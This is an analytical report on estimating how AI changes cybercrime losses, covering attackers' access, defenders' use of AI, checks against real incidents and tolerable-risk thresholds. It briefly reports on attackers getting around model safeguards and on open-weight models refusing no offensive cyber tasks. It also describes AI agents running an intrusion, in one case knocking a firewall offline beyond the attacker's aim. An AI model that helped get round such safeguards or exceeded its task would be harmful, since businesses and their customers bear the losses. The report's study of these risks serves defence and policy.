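In SaferAI's nine models, every attacker can use everything the AI can do, and defenders carry on as before. Murray and colleagues assumed that determined attackers could reach most of what AI can do, because attackers can often get around the safeguards on leading systems or use a modified open-weight system (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and change). They left out better defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders.

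Both simplifications raise the estimated losses. They were reasonable in 2025, but AI companies have since restricted access to their strongest systems, and defenders have started using those systems to find and fix flaws.

### When only some attackers get access

A modeller can allow for safeguards with one extra number, *a*, the fraction of attackers who get unrestricted use of the AI. If those attackers cause losses at the full-access rate and the others at the baseline rate, then:

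**expected loss ≈ baseline + a × (loss with full access − baseline)**

In the rough illustration for scenario 5 (ransomware attacks on small firms), the annual loss was $104 million at the baseline and $600 million with AI at the saturated level.

| Attackers with access | Expected annual loss | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $600 million | 5.8 |
| 50% | $352 million | 3.4 |
| 10% | $154 million | 1.5 |
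| None | $104 million | 1 |

Murray and colleagues suggest adding such a factor in future versions. The factor must multiply only the loss that AI adds. Multiplying the whole $600 million by 10% would give $60 million, which wrongly assumes that safeguards on AI also stop criminals who never used it.

Two Anthropic products show why access needs its own estimate. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gives unrestricted access only to vetted users. A loss estimate based only on the underlying model's benchmark score would be the same for Fable and Mythos, although attackers' chances of getting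 full use of them may differ greatly.

Nobody has published a good estimate of *a*. Companies test how often people can get around a safeguard, but that is a share of attempts, and an attacker who fails can usually try again. If 64% of attempts work and each is independent, 95% of attackers will get through within three tries. But many criminals may never try, and a company can ban those it catches. The fraction also changes over time. For example, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards after a weakness was discovered.

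### Who gets through

The formula works only if the attackers who get access are typical of all attackers. They probably aren't, because getting around safeguards takes skill and persistence. Anthropic expects attackers who could profit from its strongest systems to be motivated to try to get around their safeguards.

Suppose a tenth of attackers get through, and this tenth would have caused 60% of the added loss. The expected loss is then $402 million (104 + 0.6 × 496), compared with the $154 million the formula gives. A modeller could avoid the error by estimating access and added loss separately for each type of attacker and adding the results.

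The Frontier Model Forum suggests, however, that the most skilled attackers may get less immediate value from AI than novices do, although they could do the greatest harm. If skilled groups get past the safeguards but gain little from AI, the formula overstates the loss.

The formula can also be wrong when newcomers join. In the illustration, the number of groups rises from 10 to 18 at the saturated level. A safeguard that stopped all eight newcomers but none of the original groups would leave a loss of about $334 million. Setting *a* to 10/18 overstates that loss, giving $380 million, because the formula treats the newcomers as if they had been causing losses all along.

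### When attackers can use another system

Attackers who can't use the best AI don't have to go back to working without any. They can use the next best system available to them, so the baseline in the formula is the wrong starting point:

**expected loss ≈ loss with next-best AI + a × (loss with full access − loss with next-best AI)**

If the next-best AI is at SaferAI's state-of-the-art level, the expected loss in the illustration is $260 million a year when no attackers have access to the stronger system, and $294 million when 10% do. With 10% access, the safeguards prevent $306 million of expected losses a year. They would prevent $446 million if attackers had no other AI to use, and nothing if an equally capable system were freely available.

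Open-weight systems are the most important alternative, since their developers can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can also remove the safeguards permanently. Users often have little need to do so. For example, SaferAI found in tests that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

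Z.ai released a stronger version, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in that comparison, but SaferAI's result for the earlier version is consistent with the GLM-5.3 finding. SaferAI's assumption of full access therefore seems about right for open-weight systems.

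These systems are still behind the best restricted ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October estimate by Epoch AI, which combines cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index:

| System | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | Closed | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Open-weight | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Closed | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 165 |
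| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 171 |

Epoch AI concluded that the best open-weight system performed about as well as the best closed ones had six to seven months earlier, though some scores rest on only a few tests. In the summer, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since.

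Restricting a model can delay attackers' access to an ability by some months, though it can't prevent that access for good. Uren therefore went too far in arguing in June that the debate over restricting Mythos had become moot (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). If all the leading companies restrict their best systems, most attackers will stay about half a year behind the vetted defenders. The value of that delay depends on how much a half-year of progress would help attackers and on what defenders do with the time.

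### How defenders use AI

SaferAI's ratios measure gross uplift, the change in losses when attackers use AI and defences stay the same. Net uplift also counts the losses that defenders prevent by using AI themselves:

**net uplift = gross uplift × (loss with AI-assisted defence ÷ loss with unchanged defence)**

If attackers' AI would triple losses and defenders' AI halves what remains, the net uplift is 1.5.

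Defenders mainly use AI to find flaws in software and write patches. Organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But attackers can use a flaw until somebody fixes it, and nobody knows how many of those flaws criminals would have found. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, which can rule out a whole class of flaws, including undiscovered ones. In SaferAI's models, these methods would lower the chances of initial access and privilege escalation. They would help much less in scenario 1, where the attacker deceives an employee, or in scenario 2, where the attacker has bought a valid password.

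Large organisations can benefit sooner than small firms. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that lets corporate customers scan their own code and receive suggested patches without using Mythos directly. A person has to approve every patch. A small firm mostly runs software that other people wrote, so it has to wait for the supplier to fix a flaw before it can install the update. Some suppliers are short of staff, especially volunteers who maintain free software, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help them.

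Even widespread patching may not reduce losses in scenario 5 at first. An attempt in that model begins after a gang has found a vulnerable system, and the ten groups make only 2,000 attempts a year. If patching protected half of 100,000 vulnerable firms, the gangs would still have 50,000 to choose from, with the same chance of success against each. Losses fall only when vulnerable firms become scarce enough that gangs spend much longer looking for them. A modeller who lowered the chance of initial access for the average firm would count the benefit too early.

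### Who adopts faster and who gains more

Criminals can try a new tool the day it appears, while companies have to test it, pay for it and check that patches don't break anything. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, expects criminals to adopt AI quickly wherever it makes attacks easier, and sees evidence that they already use it for phishing and copying websites. But by September he had not seen a rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws, and his best guess is that criminals still earn enough from known ones. Attackers probably adopt AI quickly for routine work and are slower to use its most advanced abilities.

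Patches can also help attackers during the delay before users receive them, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in six recent versions of Firefox, but similar attempts against Chrome failed. Both browsers now release updates every week, which shortens the delay, but the researchers doubt that this is fast enough. They make no claim about whether open-weight AI favours attackers or defenders overall.

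Another danger is finding flaws faster than people can fix them. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". News of two in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, leaked before the fixes were ready, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet. He expects the number of known flaws to level off, but only after a long time.

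The long-run case for defenders depends on that levelling off. Existing software contains a limited number of flaws, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Developers can also check new code before release, when attackers can't yet examine it. And vetted defenders have better AI than most attackers as long as open-weight systems stay behind. The main objection is that companies keep producing new software, increasingly with AI, and may add flaws as fast as they remove them.

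AI may well help attackers sooner but help defenders more in the end. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft seem to have had something like this in mind when they signed an open letter in August about a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). We can still only guess how long that window will last.

### How attackers respond

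Attackers also react to changes in payouts, policing and defences. SaferAI's simulation treats the four risk factors as independent, but a change in one can cause a change in another.

Suppose the share of victims who pay in scenario 5 halves, from 30% to 15%. In the model, the average damage per successful attack falls from $815,000 to about $733,000 and nothing else changes. Real gangs might respond in very different ways:

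| Gangs' response | Change in annual loss |
|---|---|
| Carry on as before | −10% |
| Double their attempts to recover the lost income | +80% |
| Half of them give up | −55% |

More frequent attacks raise total losses because victims pay for recovery whether or not they pay the ransom. Ransom payments fell in 2025 while the number of attacks reached a record. Gangs may have attacked more often to make up for lost income, but an influx of new attackers could have produced the same pattern.

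A higher chance of success could increase or decrease the number of attempted attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that it makes attacks more profitable and could attract new criminals. But a gang that wants only a certain income could make half as many attempts if AI doubled its chance of success, and the damage would stay the same.

Fear of arrest gives gangs a reason to limit how many attacks they attempt. If each attempt carried a 0.1% chance of arrest, a gang making 200 attempts a year would face an 18% chance of arrest that year, and one making 400 would face a 33% chance. If AI also helped gangs avoid detection, this deterrent would weaken.

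Better defences can send attackers elsewhere. If large firms become harder to break into, ransomware groups may turn to small ones. A large firm would correctly conclude that its investment had worked, but some of the attacks it avoided would have hit small firms instead.

A modeller could make the number of attackers and their attempts depend on expected profit, then recalculate until the numbers stopped changing. This could count some effects twice, because the experts had already considered some of these reactions. For example, an expert who said that AI would raise the number of groups to 18 may already have had the higher profits in mind. The experts did not estimate how attackers would respond to better defences or lower payouts, so adding those links would carry less risk of double counting.

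### How the net effect can change sign

All the numbers in the next example are invented. Large and small firms each lose $100 million a year at the baseline. Attackers' AI has the same effect on both, but large firms improve their defences sooner. Each defence figure is the share of losses that remains after defenders use AI.

| Year | Gross uplift | Defence, large firms | Net uplift, large firms | Defence, small firms | Net uplift, small firms |
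|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

AI raises losses at large firms for two years and then lowers them. At small firms, losses stay above the baseline until the fourth year. An analyst who looked only at year 2 would conclude that AI greatly favours attackers, but would conclude the opposite from year 4 alone. Over the four years, the firms together lose $280 million more than they would without AI. If losses then stayed at the year 4 level, $50 million a year below the baseline, the firms would need more than five further years to make up the difference.

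Now suppose restrictions delay attackers' AI by a year while defenders keep to the same schedule. The gross uplift becomes 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0, and the four-year total falls from $280 million above the baseline to $10 million below it, even though the losses in year 4 are the same. Epoch AI estimates that the actual lag is only six to seven months, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. It would also depend on small firms installing the fixes in time.

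## Checking the estimates against real incidents

Murray and colleagues warn against reading SaferAI's dollar figures as forecasts, because the models assume full access to AI and unchanged defences. To test such a model, researchers first have to turn it into a prediction by stating how capable attackers' AI will be in a given year, how many attackers will have it and what defenders will do.

A testable prediction for scenario 5, ransomware attacks on small and medium firms, would give ranges for the number of attempts, the share that succeed, the ransoms paid and the total loss. The modellers would have to publish it before the data arrived, because ransomware statistics vary so much that almost any model will fit one of them afterwards.

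### Baseline, uplift and total

Modellers can check the baseline against years in which attackers had little AI. Testing the uplift is harder, because it requires comparing attackers who have AI of known capability with similar attackers who don't. Ordinary records capture only the total, which is what victims lose.

A model can get the total loss right even if its estimates of the baseline and the uplift are both wrong. A baseline of $100 million and an uplift factor of 3 give a loss of $300 million, but so does a baseline of $300 million with no uplift. Keeping AI away from criminals would prevent two-thirds of the damage in the first case and none in the second.

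The baseline will also become harder to check as more attackers adopt AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests that eventually only experiments with recruited participants may be able to measure uplift.

### Who keeps the records

Most of the recent data come from companies that sell insurance or security services. The *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) from Beazley Security, an insurer's security arm, counts the ransomware cases reported to the firm and the victims named on gangs' websites. *How AI is Impacting Cyber Risks* (2026), from the insurer Coalition, is based on claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders. Another insurer, CFC, saw ransomware rise by about a third between the 2024 and 2025 financial years, according to Insurance Business' *Ransomware attacks rise 34% as AI accelerates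 cybercrime, brokers told*.

| Producer | What it counts | What it misses | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Ransoms traceable in cryptocurrency | Recovery costs, untraced payments | Sells tracing services |
| US government | Ransoms that banks report | Payments that banks don't notice | No product to sell |
| Beazley Security | Reported cases and victims named by gangs | Victims who tell nobody and whom no gang names | Sells security services |
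| Coalition | Policyholders' claims | Uninsured firms and uncovered losses | Sells insurance and security products |
| Anthropic | Accounts banned for misuse | Attackers who use other AI or escape notice | Wants to show that it catches misuse |

The government count is the least commercial of these, but its figures for 2023 and 2024 predate the AI of October 2025, so they can't be used to test its effect.

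### More ransomware attacks, smaller payments

The simulated experts' most likely values for scenario 5 imply about 284 successful attacks a year at the state-of-the-art level, compared with 128 at the baseline. The next table shows the changes these values imply alongside the changes in the records.

| Quantity | Implied by the simulated experts | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2.2 times as many | Up about a third in a year (CFC); victims named by gangs up 66% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Beazley Security) |
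| Share of victims who pay | From 30% to 34% | From 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025 (Chainalysis) |
| Total ransoms | 2.9 times as much | Down 8% in 2025 (Chainalysis) |

The number of attacks moved in the expected direction, but payments did not. The payments are weak evidence against the uplift, because companies may refuse to pay for reasons unrelated to AI. However, a prediction of criminals' income based on the model would have been badly wrong.

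The number of named victims can also grow without more attacks, because gangs mostly name the victims who refuse to pay. At Chainalysis's rates, refusals rose from about 36 per 100 attacks in 2024 to 71 in 2025. If gangs named everyone who refused, that rise alone would have nearly doubled their lists.

Beazley Security's data are the closest match to scenario 5, in which gangs enter through a software flaw. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the share of its ransomware cases that began with an exploited external service rose from 14% to 28%, while reported cases rose by 38%. Together these figures suggest that such attacks became about 2.8 times as common in three months. The resemblance to SaferAI's 2.2 is probably a coincidence, because SaferAI compares AI with no AI, while Beazley Security compares two consecutive quarters, for one firm's cases, and only where investigators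 could tell how the attackers got in. The baseline is also unstable. SaferAI assumed that 29% of the relevant groups enter through a flaw, which is close to Beazley Security's share for the third quarter but twice its share for the second.

Insurance claims provide a check on recovery costs that ransom payments don't. Coalition's *UK 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) puts the average loss from a ransomware claim in 2025 at £202,000, or roughly $270,000. In its baseline, SaferAI assumes a loss of $815,000 per successful attack, including $650,000 for recovery. Using Coalition's average instead would cut the total baseline loss from $102 million to about $35 million.

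The two figures measure slightly different things, because a claim can follow an attack that failed halfway and a policy may not cover all of a firm's lost business. Insured firms also get professional help, and Canadian Underwriter reports that 86% of the targeted businesses in Coalition's data refused to pay. The remaining 14% is just below SaferAI's range of 15–50% for the share who pay. Coalition credits its own support for the low losses, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. Even with these caveats, a threefold gap is a good reason to re-examine the recovery cost.

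### Email fraud

In SaferAI's results, phishing by lone amateurs (scenario 1) had the largest uplift at the state-of-the-art level. Coalition's claims show something similar. In *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, Woods (2026) reports that the overall frequency of claims was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025, but claims for business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into a company's inbox, rose by 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. He sees growing evidence that AI automation contributed to the rise. His main example, a phishing service called EvilTokens, appeared only in February 2026, so it can't explain the start of the rise.

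Ransomware claims could have risen even though overall claim frequency was "stable". Ransomware made up 21% of claims in 2024, according to Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025), so a one-third rise in ransomware claims would have added only 7% to the total.

The size of the increase in email compromises can't be compared with SaferAI's estimate, because SaferAI measures dollars lost to amateurs who alter invoices, relative to a world without AI, while Coalition counts break-ins by attackers of every kind, relative to a time when many already used AI. A break-in is also only a step towards the loss in scenario 1. In 2024, 29% of email compromises led to a fraudulent transfer, with an average loss of $106,000 (Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report*). In 2025, 52% of transfer frauds began with a compromised inbox (Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report*). If the number of other transfer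 frauds did not change, 30% more compromises would mean about 16% more transfer frauds.

### Reports of AI-assisted attacks

Individual cases show what attackers can do with AI. Beazley Security investigated an intrusion carried out mostly by AI agents. The agents tried several flaws until one let them in, then spread through the network and stole data. Recovered files showed that they had kept notes and coordinated with one another. None of the techniques was new. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, describes a June intrusion at an Australian energy utility in which an AI knocked a firewall offline, although the attacker had wanted only access.

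Estimating AI's uplift from such cases requires knowing how many similar attacks succeeded without AI. Australia's spy agency co-signed a warning about AI-powered attacks in June, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026), but a warning can be checked against real incidents only if it contains a number and a date.

Even a reliable count of attacks involving AI would not show how many of them happened because of AI. For example, the figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* is compatible with very different effects. If criminals used AI in 84 of every 100 attacks but would have carried out all of them anyway, AI added no attacks, but if none of the 84 would have happened without it, AI multiplied the number of attacks by about six (100 ÷ 16).

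Counts of attackers can also mislead. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* reports 1,100 emerging threat actors in 2025, up 22.9%. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated a 20% increase in groups in scenario 5, from 10 to 12. But ISACA's figure covers new groups, including hacktivists and data sellers, while SaferAI counts established ransomware groups of one narrow type. New names can also appear because police broke up a gang and its members started again.

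### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Records of successful attacks aren't enough to tell whether attackers are succeeding at a higher rate or just making more attempts. The 284 successes in the illustration come from 2,580 attempts, each with an 11% chance of success, but about 4,400 attempts at the old rate of 6.4% would produce roughly the same number. Distinguishing the two cases requires counting failed attempts, which attackers don't publish and victims often never notice.

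AI use often leaves no trace either. A well-written email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. According to the Jackson workshop paper, public databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that most insurers are also not yet set up to track claims involving AI, which end up under other headings. Allianz has confirmed few AI losses, and the head of its AI claims centre calls them "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but Allianz would also have confirmed few losses if AI had caused little damage.

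Other things also changed in the third quarter of 2026. The number of published software flaws rose by nearly 80%, partly because software makers were using AI to search their own code. Microsoft released more than 900 fixes in September, up from the usual 50 to 150 a month. Beazley Security has observed attackers studying such fixes to find the flaws they repair, so some of the rise in exploited flaws may be a side effect of AI-assisted defence. Police also arrested prominent members of two criminal operations that quarter, which should have pushed the numbers down.

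### What a few quiet years can show

Estimates of rare, very large losses are the hardest to check. Suppose a catastrophic attack has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. One analyst thinks AI has left that chance unchanged, while another thinks AI has tripled it to 15%, which would add $2 billion a year to the expected loss. An observer gives the two views equal weight at first, then waits to see whether an attack happens.

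| Years without an attack | Likelihood if the annual chance is 5% | Likelihood if it is 15% | Observer's belief in 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 47% |
| 3 | 86% | 61% | 42% |
| 5 | 77% | 44% | 36% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 25% |

The last column is the likelihood under 15% divided by the sum of the two likelihoods. After five quiet years, the observer should still think there is more than a one-in-three chance that AI has tripled the risk. By then that AI will be long out of date. An attack in the first year would cost $20 billion and raise the observer's belief in the higher figure to 75%, a bigger change than several quiet years would produce.

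This problem affects GovAI's worm forecasts far more than SaferAI's ransomware estimate.

### The workshop's advice

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* shares some authors with SaferAI's models and UC Berkeley's threshold proposal. They are well informed but not independent, and they are frank about how hard these models are to check. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of modeling the risk.

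Jackson and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes, one of which is to measure a model's internal quality. If a large change in one input barely affects the total, an error in that input matters less. If the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent. SaferAI's ransomware model does poorly on the ranking test, since its human and simulated experts disagreed about which step AI helps most with. A model could pass both tests and still be wrong about the world.

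The other substitute is to test parts of a model by experiment. Jackson and colleagues would compare the results with the model's estimates before adding them to the model. If the results were added first, the estimates would match them and the comparison would not test the model.

They also recommend a register of every assumption, with its supporting evidence and the modellers' confidence in it, so that modellers can see which assumptions have failed when new data arrives. For example, the 30% payment rate in scenario 5 would carry a note to check each new Chainalysis figure. Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally preferred to do so after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack campaign, and not only on fixed dates. By that standard, SaferAI's models are overdue for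 an update.

If modellers revise their figures every time the evidence changes, no prediction stands long enough for anyone to test it. They could avoid this by archiving each version with its date and continuing to test the old ones.

### Controlled uplift studies

In a controlled uplift study, researchers randomly choose which participants may use AI. This deals with the attribution problem, since the two groups should differ only in their access to AI. Developers and evaluators already run such studies with novice hackers.

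SaferAI's models predict small improvements at many steps, which are hard to detect. The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted improvement, assuming the usual 5% significance level and one attempt per person.

| Step in scenario 5 | Without AI | With state-of-the-art AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 320 |
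| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 1,000 |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 6,000 |

Few studies could recruit that many skilled participants. Fewer would be needed if each person attacked several practice networks or if the study tested stronger AI. At the saturated level, where the estimate for initial access is 77%, about 110 people per group would be enough. A smaller study could still rule out very large effects.

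Uplift studies may also exaggerate the uplift, because people who now work with AI every day could perform worse in the group without it than hackers did in 2022. These studies are the best available test of the chance of success, but they cannot show how many people will take up crime, how often they will attack or whether their victims will pay, so the other three factors need different evidence.

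### Forecasts, shared records and rival models

Scored forecasts could cover some of those factors. Before 2027, SaferAI could publish two sets of forecasts for that year's ransom payments and email compromise claims, one with its estimated uplift and one without.

A common scoring method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the version with uplift gives a 70% chance that email claims will rise by at least 20%, and the version without gives 30%. If claims rise that much, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.49. One question proves little, and a single cause, such as a wave of arrests, could affect several answers. A few dozen questions over two or three years would begin to show which version predicts better. They would cost very little compared with another expert survey, but they would reveal almost nothing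 about catastrophes.

Better records would improve both the forecasts and the baseline. AI developers can see how some attackers use their systems but rarely learn what the victims lost, while insurers know the losses but seldom know whether the attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues propose a neutral body to collect this information. They cite aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system because companies had hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They also suggest legal protection for those who report in good faith.

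To be useful for risk models, the reports would have to include failed attacks and the step at which each one stopped. Near misses would be especially useful for estimating tail risk, because they happen more often than disasters. Shared data would still not prove causation, because the criminals who adopt AI first may already be more skilled than others.

The last proposal is to have several teams model the same scenario. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but AI risk modellers have no comparable record yet, so for now any weights would be guesses. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share inputs. If two teams took recovery costs from the same Sophos survey, any error in the survey would affect both estimates.

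Jackson and colleagues argue that models that give different dollar estimates can still be useful if they rank the possible safeguards in the same order. A difference between estimates can also be useful when two teams model the same attack. If a second team modelled scenario 5 without seeing SaferAI's numbers and got a total five times as high, the two teams could compare their inputs one by one to find out whether the gap came from the number of gangs, the recovery cost or the effect of AI. SaferAI and GovAI have modelled different attacks, so neither model can be used to check the other.

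## Using the estimates to set a tolerable level of risk

A company deciding whether to release an AI system has to set a limit on how much extra harm is acceptable, estimate how much the system would add, and choose what to do if the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the system is over the limit. Risk models provide only the estimate.

Two people can agree that a system would add $400 million a year to losses from cybercrime and still disagree about whether to release it, and better data can't settle that disagreement. One would release it because the losses are small next to the value of the work it would do, while the other would hold it back because the victims never agreed to that trade.

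Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers and democratic debate to set the risk tolerance, meaning the amount of harm a decision-maker is willing to accept. In one arrangement they describe, developers estimate the harm, independent experts audit the estimate, and a regulator compares it with a limit fixed in advance. In their threshold proposal, Jackson and colleagues similarly call the choice "societal, not statistical". They add that people mostly don't choose to run the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and that public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. If a company sets its own limit, it profits from the release while people outside the company bear most of the losses.

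### Forms of tolerance

A decision-maker can cap the expected loss that AI adds, the probability of losses above a set amount, or the ratio of the loss with AI to the baseline loss. A cap on expected added loss is in dollars, so it is easy to compare with the cost of a safeguard. A cap on probability limits tail risk. A cap on the ratio is less sensitive to errors in the baseline, because a wrong count of criminal gangs, for example, affects both the loss with AI and the baseline loss.

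The three can lead to different conclusions about the same system. In a hypothetical case, a country loses $0.9 billion a year to routine attacks and has a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $20 billion.

| | Limit | Without AI | With AI, central estimate | With AI, upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine losses | – | $0.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
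| Expected annual loss | – | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Added expected loss | $0.5 billion | – | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Ratio to baseline | 1.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

On the central estimate, the system stays within the dollar cap and the ratio cap but has twice the permitted chance of a catastrophe. At the upper end of the range, it exceeds all three limits.

Touzet and colleagues describe two related measures that banks use. Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed at a given confidence level, such as 95%. Expected shortfall is the average loss when losses exceed that amount. In the invented case, the 95% value at risk rises only from $0.9 billion to $1.0 billion, because a 2% chance of catastrophe lies entirely within the worst 5% of years. Expected shortfall for those years rises from $2.9 billion to $9 billion. A regulator worried about catastrophes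 would therefore learn very little from value at risk.

Ratio caps have a different weakness, which is that they mean little unless they specify which losses are in the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from all cybercrime worldwide, about $500 billion a year, and estimates that public access to a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion, a ratio of only 1.14. In the rough illustration of SaferAI's scenario 5 (ransomware attacks on small firms), state-of-the-art AI adds $156 million, a ratio of 2.5. Under the limits in the table, the ransomware scenario would pass the dollar cap and fail the ratio cap, while the worldwide estimate would fail the dollar cap and pass the ratio cap.

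### When the estimate is uncertain

Safeguards may have to be stronger if the company plans for the upper end of the estimate instead of the central estimate. Suppose the added risk in the invented case is proportional to the share of attackers who get unrestricted access. To reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 1%, the company would have to deny unrestricted access to two-thirds of attackers under the central estimate and eight-ninths under the upper end.

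Choosing between the average estimate of risk and a higher, more cautious one is another value judgement. If the modellers think there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 5%, someone who cares only about expected harm would use the average, 2.3%. Using 5% instead means treating the release of a dangerous system as a worse mistake than the restriction of a safe one. A complete tolerance therefore needs a confidence level as well as a limit, such as "95% confidence that the added expected loss is below $0.5 billion".

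The upper end is also only as reliable as the range, and no range covers attacks the modellers failed to imagine. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main limitation of current risk analysis and warns against inferring future risks only from past ones.

In the five industries that Touzet and colleagues reviewed, regulators and operators impose fixed requirements as well as using probabilities. An airliner has to be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the most severe AI risks, but acknowledge that developers can't yet provide them for systems whose workings they don't fully understand.

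A stress test is more achievable. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes a similar exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an invented attack and asks insurers what they would lose. The 2026 scenario combines a plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole insurance programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

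Carpenter and colleagues propose an equivalent of the Treasury's exercise for AI catastrophes. It would provide damage estimates from people who price losses for a living, which SaferAI and GovAI both lacked. But the Treasury's exercise estimates what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. An AI version could therefore show whether insurers would survive a particular disaster, but not whether an AI system's expected loss was below a cap.

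### What developers have published

None of the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026 contains a dollar limit or a probability of harm. Google DeepMind's comes closest, because it applies when a system gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the right quantity, but the threshold gives no figure for "severe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework with almost the same wording at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommended that the company state its maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity.

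Anthropic's policy used to list cyber operations as a possible danger without setting an exact threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

Some companies put numbers on part of a threshold. Meta's threshold refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, including through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, similarly defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

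A tolerable level of risk must specify both a severity and a probability. A $1 billion attack adds $100 million to the expected annual loss if it has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, but only $100,000 if the chance is 1 in 10,000. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that limits on risk would measure the danger more directly than capability thresholds do, but considers them hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain.

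Anterola and colleagues tried to supply a number anyway by comparing their $67.9 billion estimate with the $1 billion in California's definition. To bring expected harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them (1 ÷ 67.9).

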